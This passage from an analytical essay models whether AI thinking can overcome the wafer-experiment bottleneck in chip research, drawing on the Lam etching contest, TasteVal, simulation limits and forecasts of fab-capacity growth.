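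Cunningham and colleagues propose random assignment for AI companies. A chipmaker would need the same, with very large differences in cognitive labour between groups. The last column shows roughly how many teams each group needs for an 80% chance of telling a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1. The estimates assume that teams with identical resources differ in speed by about 40% through luck and skill, that λ is 1, and that half the teams get extra AI labour with the same number of lots.

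| Extra thinking | Speedup if σ = 0.7 | Speedup if σ = 1 | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.48 | 1.52 | 4,000 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 4.0 | 32 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 16 | 3 |

If λ is 0.5, each group needs about four times as many teams. The calculation also assumes an α of exactly 0.4. A tenfold increase in thinking speeds up research by almost the same amount if α is 0.3 and σ is 0.7 (3.9-fold) as it does if α is 0.4 and σ is 1 (4.0-fold), so the wages and tool prices in the first table matter as much as the results.

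Fabs already track every lot through every step, so most of the physical records exist. Matching them to engineers' hours and results would take more work, and companies guard all three kinds of data closely. A shared research fab such as imec in Belgium, which works with TSMC and many of its competitors, might be better placed to run the trial and publish the result.

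## Whether better thinking and simulation can replace wafers

A low σ would hold chip research back only if more thinking also left each test lot about as informative as it is today. If better researchers could learn from one lot what now takes ten, the same fab would support ten times as much research.

### More thinking and better experiments

A lab can gain from AI by having more thinking of today's quality. This is substitution along the CES formula, in which L rises and E stays the same. It can also gain because the thinking gets better, so that researchers choose more revealing experiments and draw more from the results. Let B stand for how much a lab learns from each lot, with today's level set to 1. The lab's effective experiment input is then B × E, and the formula becomes

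F = [α(B × E)^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With σ below one and unlimited thinking, the L term disappears as before, which leaves

ceiling = B × E × (1/α)^(σ/(1−σ))

The ceiling therefore rises in proportion to B. With α at 0.4, σ at 0.7 and E at 1, the ceiling is 8.5 today, 17 if B doubles and 85 if B rises tenfold.

Raising B helps less when thinking is scarce. If every lot became five times as informative, a lab with today's engineers would raise its research input only 1.7-fold. With a thousand times as much thinking, the same improvement would raise F from 7.1 to 30, while increasing L another fivefold instead would raise it only to 7.8.

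If AI gets better as it gets more plentiful, F may never reach a ceiling. Suppose B rises by 26% with every tenfold increase in L. F is then 13 after a thousandfold increase in L and 33 after a millionfold increase, compared with 7.1 and 8.4 if B stays constant. F keeps rising by about 26% with each further tenfold increase.

B also changes the condition for the feedback loop to accelerate progress. Once thinking is abundant, better chips can speed up research only by raising B. If 1% better chips raise B by b%, progress accelerates as long as b × r is above 1. Each doubling of chip performance would therefore have to make lots about 15% more informative if r is 5, and almost 50% more informative with *GATE*'s r of 1.8.

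To avoid counting any gain twice, B should include only what a lab could not get by hiring more engineers like those it has.

### Lam Research's etching contest

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, measured something close to B for one manufacturing step. They turned recipe development into a game.

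The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature. A simulator then gave them a picture of the hole's cross-section and six measurements, such as its depth and its width at the top. A player won when all six measurements met their targets.

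Based on real costs, each recipe was priced at $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch of recipes added $1,000 for running the machine. The aim was to reach the target for the least money. Random guessing was very unlikely to work, since only 0.003% of 35,000 random recipes met the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also played for comparison. The engineers tried four recipes at a time on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings. They improved quickly at first, then slowed near the target, where they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The winner, a senior engineer, spent $105,000, enough for about 84 recipes in 21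 batches of four.

Their opponents were three algorithms that used *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next recipe by balancing the model's prediction against its uncertainty. The algorithms had no built-in knowledge of plasmas. They began with 32 random recipes, then tried one per batch. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run that had spent $105,000 without meeting the target. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. The researchers let one of the failed runs continue past that limit, and it met the target at $739,000.

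#### Engineer first, algorithm last

Kanarik and colleagues then let the winning engineer start the job and an algorithm finish it. The engineer gave the algorithm the results up to one of five points in the game, along with narrower ranges for the settings. A random recipe within those ranges had a 0.27% chance of meeting the target, 90 times the chance before the ranges were narrowed.

When the engineer handed over to the algorithms at the earliest point, they still usually did worse than the engineer working alone. At the third point, the best algorithm reduced the median cost to $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone. Later handovers cost more because the engineer had spent money on fine-tuning that the algorithm did better.

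Experience roughly halved the cost and a fairly simple algorithm halved it again, which suggests that each raised B about twofold. The cost could have fallen much further, since a player who guessed the right recipe first time would have paid $2,000, a 26th of the median for the combined strategy. Current AI models also contain a good deal of knowledge about plasma physics, which the algorithms of 2023 lacked. Kanarik and colleagues expected that building such knowledge into the algorithms would let engineers hand over to them earlier.

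The game tracked the cost of experiments but not the time they would take. If the first 32 random recipes are counted as one batch, an algorithm needed another 36 batches to spend $105,000, compared with about 21 for the engineer. The cheaper strategy could therefore take longer in a real lab.

The simulator also made the problem easier. In Silicon Semiconductor's interview *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, one of the researchers explained that a colleague had suggested a virtual contest to avoid the noise and variability of real wafers. The researchers could then repeat the game hundreds of times, but noise is a large part of what makes real experiments uninformative. The game also covered only one step, so a recipe could not cause problems in later steps. The benchmark was one engineer's single attempt, which may have been lucky.

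### AI-designed recipes on real wafers

Much of the later work has stayed in software. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) generates plasma-etching recipes and tests them only in simulation, because real trials cost too much. Its recipe reached a simulated etch depth of 2,256, just inside the permitted range of 2,250 to 2,750, which leaves almost no margin for the variation of a real machine. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model process manuals and a commercial design tool, and has it develop recipes for adjusting mask patterns so that they print correctly. The model may run the tool ten times per case, and it uses no wafers.

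Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used real production wafers in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Laser dicing cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. Their process had three passes and 11 settings, and a good recipe had to cut quickly without cracking or weakening the chips. An algorithm proposed recipes, the machine made the cuts and a technician measured them.

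To save chips, Leeftink and colleagues used only a microscope to assess the first 117 trials. For the next 57, they added strength tests, which break about 20 chips per recipe. They then checked the final recipes on fresh wafers.

| Recipe | Wafers per hour | Met the requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe for other products | 3.70 | No, chipping in half the cuts |
| Engineer, starting from the standard recipe | 3.01 | Yes |
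| Best recipe that the algorithm tried | 2.81 | Yes |
| Recipe that its final model rated best | 3.25 | Yes |
| Same model, told to favour speed | 3.34 | No, 16% corner cracks |
| Engineer, starting from the model's best recipe | 4.03 | Yes |

The model's best recipe was 8% faster than the engineer's, and the engineer's refinement of it was 34% faster. But the algorithm took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer normally needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. It replaced expert labour without saving any wafers, so in the formula it supplied L and left B roughly unchanged.

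The failed recipe in the table also shows the limits of prediction. The model had learnt from 174 trials on the same kind of wafer, yet the first real test of its fast recipe produced cracks.

Testing dicing also uses unusually few wafers, since about 44 trials fitted on each one, whereas an etching recipe usually treats the whole wafer at once. Materials researchers can similarly run many tests on a combinatorial library, a single sample whose composition varies from place to place. *Bayesian Co-Navigation of a Computational Physical Model and AFM Experiment* (2025) combines such a library with a physical model and an automated atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a tiny tip. Fitting more tests on each sample raises B even if the researchers are no cleverer.

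### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

The best measurement of B comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. It defined this skill as a multiplier on computing power. A model that matches an expert's score with half the computing power has a multiplier of 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks of the kind that AI companies work on, such as choosing the text to train a small language model on. The AI under test acted as a researcher. It could describe experiments and read reports about them, but a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and assigned at least two to each task. The experts worked under the same limits with the same coding AI, and the models were compared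 with the best human attempt on each task.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it took 14 months to double. The models' final scores doubled only about every 15 months.

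#### From AI experiments to wafers

In early 2025, Inference Magazine argued that automated researchers would have only a limited effect until they had better intuition than the best people about which experiments will work. They now have better intuition on these tasks. In a fab, a B of 2.3 would raise the ceiling from 8.5 to about 20.

The test may fit chips well in one respect, because its experiments ran one after another, and process engineers also have to finish one learning cycle before they can use its results in the next. In the test, a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time with the same equipment. If a new process takes six cycles, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut that to two or three. But the process still needs at least one cycle, so the multiplier can't exceed six, however capable the AI is, unless each cycle achieves a bigger improvement. If the multiplier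 started at 2.3 and doubled every three months, it would reach that limit in less than five months.

AI could also keep thinking during the long wait for wafers. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Opus 5.0, do this while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the gain is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. In a fab, however, an AI would have weeks to think about each lot and could reread every earlier measurement.

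Other features of the test favour the AI. Scoring an experiment usually took less than ten minutes and involved little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models roughly halved. Much of the knowledge about training AI models is public, whereas chipmakers keep their recipes secret. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much the result varied by chance. The strongest human researchers did this first and then ignored improvements smaller than the variation. An engineer who skipped this step in a fab could spend months pursuing a difference between two wafers that was due to chance.

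The models also succeeded without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no invented components, and the human submissions contained none either. Like the later part of the Lam contest, these tasks mostly rewarded refining what was already known. Choosing which new transistor to develop is a different skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to write. The agents were better at finding general directions than at choosing concrete approaches, and fell well short of the human researchers overall. However, agreement with other researchers is an imperfect measure of good judgment, because a very good proposal might not match any of their papers.

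### Process and device simulation

An engineer who could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models had closed about half the gap between guessing that the score would stay the same as last time and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

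Chip engineers make such predictions with two kinds of software. *Process simulation* calculates the shape and composition of a structure after each manufacturing step. *Device simulation* calculates how current flows through that structure. Both work well where engineers know the equations and input values, as they do for light passing through a mask or electric fields in a familiar transistor. They work less well for chemical reactions on a surface, atoms moving along the boundary between two materials, or defects that nobody has seen before.

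Lam's simulator relied on experimental measurements. It converted the 11 settings into about a dozen quantities, such as how many ions reach the wafer and how easily molecules stick to it. Kanarik and colleagues calculated these from established physics where they could, and otherwise used relationships measured in earlier experiments. They then adjusted the simulator until it reproduced real etching data, though only qualitatively.

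Each simulation took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, so testing 35,000 random recipes, enough to find about one winner, would have taken at most 93,000 core-hours. At five cents per core-hour, that is under $5,000, compared with $52,000 for the best strategy in the contest. If the simulator had matched real wafers exactly, this random search would have been the cheaper method. Engineers still pay for wafers because the simulator isn't accurate enough, and cheaper computing alone would not change that.

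#### What cheaper computing can fix

Better chips would reduce some of the simulation errors. To save time, Lam's simulator divided space into steps of 25 nanometres. With the simplest method, making the steps ten times finer would take about 10,000 times as much computing, because there would be a thousand times as many cells and ten times as many time steps. If chips improve by 35% a year, the finer simulation would cost as much as today's in about 31 years, but a burst of AI-driven progress could make that happen much sooner.

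Running a simulation on a finer grid can't supply an unknown reaction rate. Researchers can calculate some of these rates from quantum mechanics, but with standard methods, doubling the number of atoms takes about eight times as much computing. A thousandfold improvement in chips would therefore allow calculations with ten times as many atoms. A cube of silicon 10 nanometres wide contains about 50,000 atoms, far more than such calculations usually handle. AI can learn faster approximations from smaller calculations, but it then needs measurements to find where they fail.

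How far simulation can raise B depends on the share of questions that still need a wafer. If simulation answers nine questions in ten, the remaining lots each support ten times as much research, so B can reach 10. If it answers 99 in a hundred, B can reach 100. The earlier example with ten equally important tasks, four of them in the fab, shows how the gains build up. The ceiling rises as simulation takes over more of the fab tasks and the lab moves its fab capacity to the rest:

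| Tasks that still need the fab | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 |

Replacing the last wafers with simulation is worth the most but is likely to be the hardest, because engineers will simulate the easiest tasks first. The lab would also need years to move its capacity between process steps, since an etching machine can't deposit a film.

Some researchers expect most experiments to move into software. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review article, predicts that physical runs will become only "sparse, information-rich probes for calibration and validation". Learning would then depend less on the number of split lots and more on how far engineers could trust the simulation. Lam Research already sells a product along these lines. Its October 2026 blog post, *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize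 DRAM Yield*, promotes a calibrated virtual copy of a memory-chip process as a way to find recurring faults with fewer wafers, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

Simulation is a growing substitute for wafers, but engineers have to keep calibrating it. A simulator is most reliable for materials and shapes close to those on the wafers engineers used to calibrate it, and each new generation of chips goes beyond that range. Whether the share of questions that need wafers shrinks depends on whether simulators improve faster than processes change.

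### Can thinking get round unknown physics?

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that research has weaker bottlenecks than factories, so elasticity estimates for manufacturing, such as Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7, are too low for AI research. Several of his reasons concern B.

Factory data leave out the effect of smarter or faster workers. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. A washing machine factory would gain much less from a brilliant workforce. Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments, which have no equivalent in a factory. And AI research can advance by several routes, such as better data, cleverer small experiments or better tools built around existing models, so it can advance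 without much computing if any one of these routes works without it.

Davidson adds that the biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so companies can run fewer experiments near that scale than they could ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, he argues, progress in AI algorithms would have slowed down. He still allows for serious bottlenecks, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise the effective computing power for training AI by five orders of magnitude in less than a year.

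Some of this applies to chips. Short loops are small experiments, and designers can improve a chip without waiting for a better transistor. But AI developers can run more experiments as their algorithms become more efficient, whereas full lots take longer with each generation. The historical argument is weaker too. The 18-fold rise in the industry's research effort included spending on wafers and machines, so a shortage of lots may never have slowed research.

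Davidson's essay has no chip example. The best one for his side is the Lam contest, where an algorithm with no knowledge of plasmas halved the cost of developing a process after an expert had made a good start. The saving came from choosing experiments better, on the kind of task that takes up much of a process engineer's time.

The opposing view is that some physics is unknown until someone measures it. Kanarik and colleagues call this the "little data" problem. Near the target, settings interact in complicated ways, so even a good model needs new measurements there. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that ten times more computing would make the programme "maybe five times faster". With the usual weight of 0.4 on experiments and a σ of 0.7, the CES formula gives only a twofold speedup. A fivefold speedup would need a weight of about 0.7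 to 0.8, depending on σ. The remark was offhand and about software, but the rough estimate of the weight for TSMC was similar, at 0.6 to 0.8. With a weight that high, nearly all the benefit of AI would have to come from raising B.

The best chip example on this side is the unreliable spread-on insulator that IBM paired with its new copper wires. TSMC avoided that mistake because it had learnt from wafers, not theory, when an earlier spread-on insulator failed in its own chips. Rare faults are hard to study with few wafers, however clever the engineers are. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one chip in 10,000, an engineer has to test about 30,000 chips, or 60 wafers at 500 chips each. A fault that affects one chip in a million would take 6,000 wafers, or 240 lots, which would keep the imaginary lab busy for more than two months.

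Better thinking can shorten this search by finding the cause, but someone has to suspect that cause before looking for it.

Thinking probably saves the most wafers when engineers are choosing between recipes, and the fewest when they need to rule out a fault they haven't imagined. The Lam and TasteVal results make a B of about 2 believable for choosing recipes, although Leeftink and colleagues saved no wafers. A B of 10 would require engineers to trust simulators for nine questions in ten. For process research in the first years after automation, a B between 1 and 5 seems a reasonable guess, which puts the ceiling between 8.5 and 42 if σ is 0.7 and α is 0.4.

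## Whether the supply of experiments can grow

Even if a lab learns no more from each lot, it can run more lots. The ceiling of 8.5 holds only if the lab stays at 100 lots a month forever, but chip companies buy new machines every year. The argument's last premise is therefore that the experiment input E grows slowly. If E grew fast enough, the ceiling would rise too quickly to be a real limit.

### A moving ceiling

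When σ is below one, research input ends up growing at the pace of the slower input. Dividing the CES formula by E shows why:

F/E = [α + (1−α)(L/E)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If cognitive labour keeps growing faster than experiments, L/E rises without limit. Because ρ is negative, (L/E)^ρ shrinks towards zero and F/E approaches α^(1/ρ), which is 8.5 when α is 0.4 and σ is 0.7. Once F/E is close to that limit, F grows only about as fast as E, for example by about 25% a year if E grows by 25%.

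F's growth takes a few years to slow to nearly that of E. Suppose thinking grows tenfold every year and E by 25%. At first, F grows at a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year. After three years, growth has slowed to 52% a year, after five years to 30%, and it keeps falling towards 25%. If σ were one, growth would not slow like this. The rule holds for any pair of complements. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, for example, growth slows as human researchers become the scarce input.

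Suppose thinking is unlimited from the first day. The next table shows the ceiling for three growth rates of E, and how fast chips would improve in the long run for two values of r, the returns to research.

| Growth of E per year | Ceiling after 5 years | Ceiling after 10 years | Long-run chip improvement per year, r = 5 | Long-run chip improvement per year, r = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 22 | 61% | 19% |
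| 25% | 26 | 79 | 3-fold | 50% |
| 100% | 271 | 8,700 | 32-fold | 3.5-fold |

Unlimited thinking gives research one large boost, after which its pace depends on how fast E grows. Under Moore's law, chips improved by 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%, so with r at 5, a fab supply growing by 10% a year would eventually improve chips faster than Moore's law did. With *GATE*'s r of 1.8, chips would improve more slowly than under Moore's law. The bottom row could not hold for more than a few years, because chips would reach their physical limits.

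A lab also has to add machines just to run the same number of lots, because each chip generation needs more mask layers. If each generation lasts two years and adds 5% to 15% more layers, a lab that increases its machine hours by 10% a year can run only about 3% to 7% more full lots each year.

### The price of more lots

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States, estimates that a leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. TSMC's whole research budget in 2025 was roughly $8 billion, so one fab costs as much as one to three years of TSMC's research. An EUV machine costs about $300 million and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. These figures are only approximate, because the engineer wrote the post with a lot of help from an AI model, and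 it gives ASML's output as both 65 EUV machines a year and 65 a quarter, of which only the yearly figure is believable.

A research line can be much smaller than a production fab. The ten EUV machines in SemiAnalysis's estimate for TSMC's 3nm process could handle six times as many wafers as the hypothetical lab runs. At the newer price, they would cost $3 billion. They would also take about 15% of ASML's yearly output. Production fabs want those machines too, so in the short run research labs can get more of them mainly by outbidding the fabs.

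Staffing is a smaller obstacle to running more experiments. Machines already do nearly all the work on wafers in a leading-edge fab, and technicians maintain and repair the machines. Entry-level technicians can train in eight to ten weeks, though a full qualification takes two years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fields which depend on experiments could still speed up a great deal, first by moving people into running more experiments in parallel and later by using robots. Adding people is one of the quicker ways to run more experiments, and it could work well in a biology lab with spare benches. It would help less in a fab, where extra technicians can't etch more wafers without another etching machine.

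The Samsung engineer cites an industry projection that leading-edge fab capacity will grow by 14% a year. The post's guess of a 20% to 30% uplift from AI would raise that to 17% or 18%, close to the 17% annual growth in research equipment in the Full Takeoff Model.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which sudden demand made production of complicated goods grow much faster than chip capacity does now. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. Western production of artillery shells was flat before Russia invaded Ukraine and grew 1.7-fold a year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. The same change would raise the growth factor of leading-edge chip capacity from 1.14 to between 1.6 and 2.5, which is growth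 of 60% to 150% a year.

This is probably too optimistic for fabs. Wartime governments converted car factories to make tanks and planes, but there is no stock of idle cleanrooms to convert. Denain and Rivière themselves note that the precision gears that limit robot production, unlike chips, need no cleanroom and have tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres. They find that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, but they have car and robot factories in mind, and a fab takes longer.

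### Borrowing wafers from production

A chipmaker that can't wait for new machines can run experiments on the ones it uses for customers. The share of wafer capacity that a company like TSMC uses for research is secret, but suppose it is 5%. Moving another 5% of capacity to research would double the number of experiments within weeks, but it would also reduce sales by about 5%. For TSMC in 2025, that would have been roughly NT$200 billion, or more than 80% of its research budget. Moving enough capacity to run ten times as many experiments would cut output for customers by nearly half.

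Diverting fab capacity to experiments would not be worthwhile today, because doubling experiments (E) with the same engineers raises research input only 1.29-fold if σ is 0.7. With a thousand times as much cognitive labour, the same doubling raises research input 1.9-fold. Automation therefore makes diversion more attractive, and might lead companies to do it that would never consider it now.

Some of the lost output would be AI chips, which supply cognitive labour. Losing them hardly matters once cognitive labour is abundant. If it were a thousand times today's level, cutting it by 10% would lower research input by less than 1%.

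There is also a practical limit, because production machines suit the current generation of chips, and research on the next one may need tools that no production line has yet.

Moving fab capacity from production to research also reduces what a company learns from production. Trammell and Korinek suggest that what people learn from ordinary economic activity may complement research, so that even a huge number of brilliant automated researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate more of that knowledge. TSMC's spread-on insulator fits this, since it failed only in volume production. A company that turned half its fab over to research would run many more experiments but see fewer of the faults that only show up in large volumes.

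### More lots, the same wait

Extra machines let a fab run more experiments at once but don't shorten the wait for each wafer, so they help less when engineers need one result before they can choose the next experiment.

Suppose a new process requires six decisions, and each is a choice among eight recipes. If the decisions don't affect one another, the lab can test all 48 recipes in a single pass through the fab. If the best choice at each step depends on the choice before it, the lab needs six rounds of eight tests, unless it tests combinations of recipes in advance, most of which it won't use.

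| Rounds through the fab | Recipes to test | Compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 1 |
| 3 | 192 | 4 times |
| 2 | 1,024 | 21 times |
| 1 | 262,144 | 5,461 times |

Going twice as fast, in three rounds, takes four times as many experiments, and going six times as fast, in one round, takes over five thousand times as many. In the idea production function, the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.5 for the cut to three rounds and 0.21 for the cut to one. If E doubled every year, the lab would have enough experiments for three rounds after two years, but it would take more than twelve years to have enough for one.

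If better thinking let engineers rule out six of the eight recipes at each step without a test, one round would need only 64 recipes, not many more than the 48 they run now. So abundant thinking might save time mainly by making it practical to run many branches at once.

Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme version, in which the growth rate of technology approaches a fixed maximum as the number of researchers rises, perhaps because experiments have to follow one another. Automation then brings growth to that maximum sooner but does not push it higher. They add that better technology might raise the maximum, but that today we can only speculate about how much.

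Ord reaches a related result by considering the generation time, the length of one round of the feedback loop. The loops that could improve AI range from seconds, for an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, to decades, for designing a successor to EUV lithography. He thinks each has a minimum length. Once a loop reaches that minimum, growth becomes exponential if each round improves the system by the same percentage, or linear if each round adds the same amount.

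Solomonoff's model of AI speeding up Moore's law shows how much the minimum matters. In the model, each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and chip speed becomes infinite after four years.

With a fab in the model, Chiang's six learning cycles per generation, at 14 weeks in the fab each, take 84 weeks and leave 20 weeks of a two-year generation for thinking. Faster chips shorten only those 20 weeks. The first doubling of chip speed takes 104 weeks, the second 94 and the third 89, and no later one takes less than 84. After four years, chip speed has doubled twice. More test lots would not change this unless they let the engineers skip cycles, as in the table, or make more progress in each one.

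### Robots that build fabs

The case for fast growth in E depends on automating physical work as well as thinking. The chip production loop of Davidson and colleagues automates both, down to mining the raw materials.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes two early stages of growth in physical output. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors, which might raise output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run companies, and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. In the second, robots take over and build more robots. To estimate how fast they could multiply, Forethought notes that American manufacturing produces about half the value of its factories and machines each year, so a sector that made only copies of itself would double in about two years. If AI also ran the machines better, the doubling time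 would fall to a year or less.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure using a different method. He takes the American government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, replaces the workers with robots, and calculates that the whole system could double about once a year at its fastest. Today's economy grows more slowly mainly because it consumes four fifths of what it makes, since there would be no workers for extra factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* allows for further improvements, such as using the cheapest production methods of any era, and puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

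Binder expects the first doubling to be much slower, taking several years, because the economy makes few of the machine tools needed for expansion. Electricity supply would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

The threefold gain from better-run companies carries over less well to fabs, because it comes from the gap between average firms and the best ones, and the companies doing leading-edge chip research are already among the best. Extra workers don't help much where machines do the work, but building a fab takes a great deal of construction labour, so AI-directed crews and robots could help there.

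Long construction times mostly delay the growth of E. If everything else in the economy doubled yearly and a fab took three years to build, companies would have to start building eight times as many fabs as they currently needed. They could do this, and fab capacity would then double yearly too, after a three-year delay. Suppliers with no substitute are a harder problem. An experiment needs lithography, etching and measurement in fairly fixed proportions, so the slower-input rule applies inside E as well. If ASML can expand its output of lithography machines by only 20% a year, doubling the number of etching machines won't double the number of full lots at the newest generation.

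### Where the forecasts part

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating research alone would matter much less than people expect. Once experiments run short, running more of them requires the physical work of making more hardware. AI could speed up that work, but only if companies used it throughout the chip supply chain and probably in the industries it depends on.

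Epoch AI's evidence is indirect. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that one depends on the other. Programming tools and laboratory machines have already automated much research work without causing explosive progress. Formal research also explains only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while capital accumulation explains about half. Epoch AI concedes that this evidence is weak and that σ in AI research could be one or more.

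Economists in the "weak link" tradition are similarly cautious. Jones and Tonetti let AI automate the production of both goods and ideas, and fit their model to the pace of past automation. In the model, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, contrasts such results with the more explosive growth in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

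Still, the two camps partly agree. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* accepts that if AI automates all labour, standard models predict accelerating growth, because every input can then expand along with output. Forethought expects progress in some technologies to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because those technologies will lack the physical infrastructure for experiments until then.

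Forethought and Epoch AI differ over how long E stays nearly fixed after AI takes over cognitive work. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to fill the gap until robots follow. Epoch AI's essay doubts that there will be much of a gap, because a researcher's job includes handling equipment and running long projects. It counts only six of a medical scientist's fourteen typical tasks as pure reasoning. It argues that by the time AI can do the whole job, it can do most other jobs too, and broad automation will already be expanding the economy that supplies the experiments.

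The next table shows how the competing growth rates would change the ceiling, with α at 0.4 and σ at 0.7. The last column assumes that the first new research capacity opens three years after thinking is automated.

| Basis for the growth of E | Growth per year | Ceiling after 5 years | Ceiling after 5 years, with a 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung engineer's guess for leading-edge fabs | 17–18% | 19 | 12 |
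| Wartime expansions | 60–150% | 89–830 | 22–53 |
| Robot economy that doubles yearly | 100% | 271 | 34 |
| Robot economy that doubles every 4 to 8 months | 180–700% | 1,500–280,000 | 68–540 |

The forecasts of the five-year ceiling differ by a factor of more than ten thousand without a delay, but with a delay the first three rows lie between 12 and 53. So for the first few years, the date when new fab capacity opens matters more than how fast it grows afterwards. That date is easier to track than anything else in the argument, because companies order lithography machines a year or more ahead and start building fabs two to four years before opening them.
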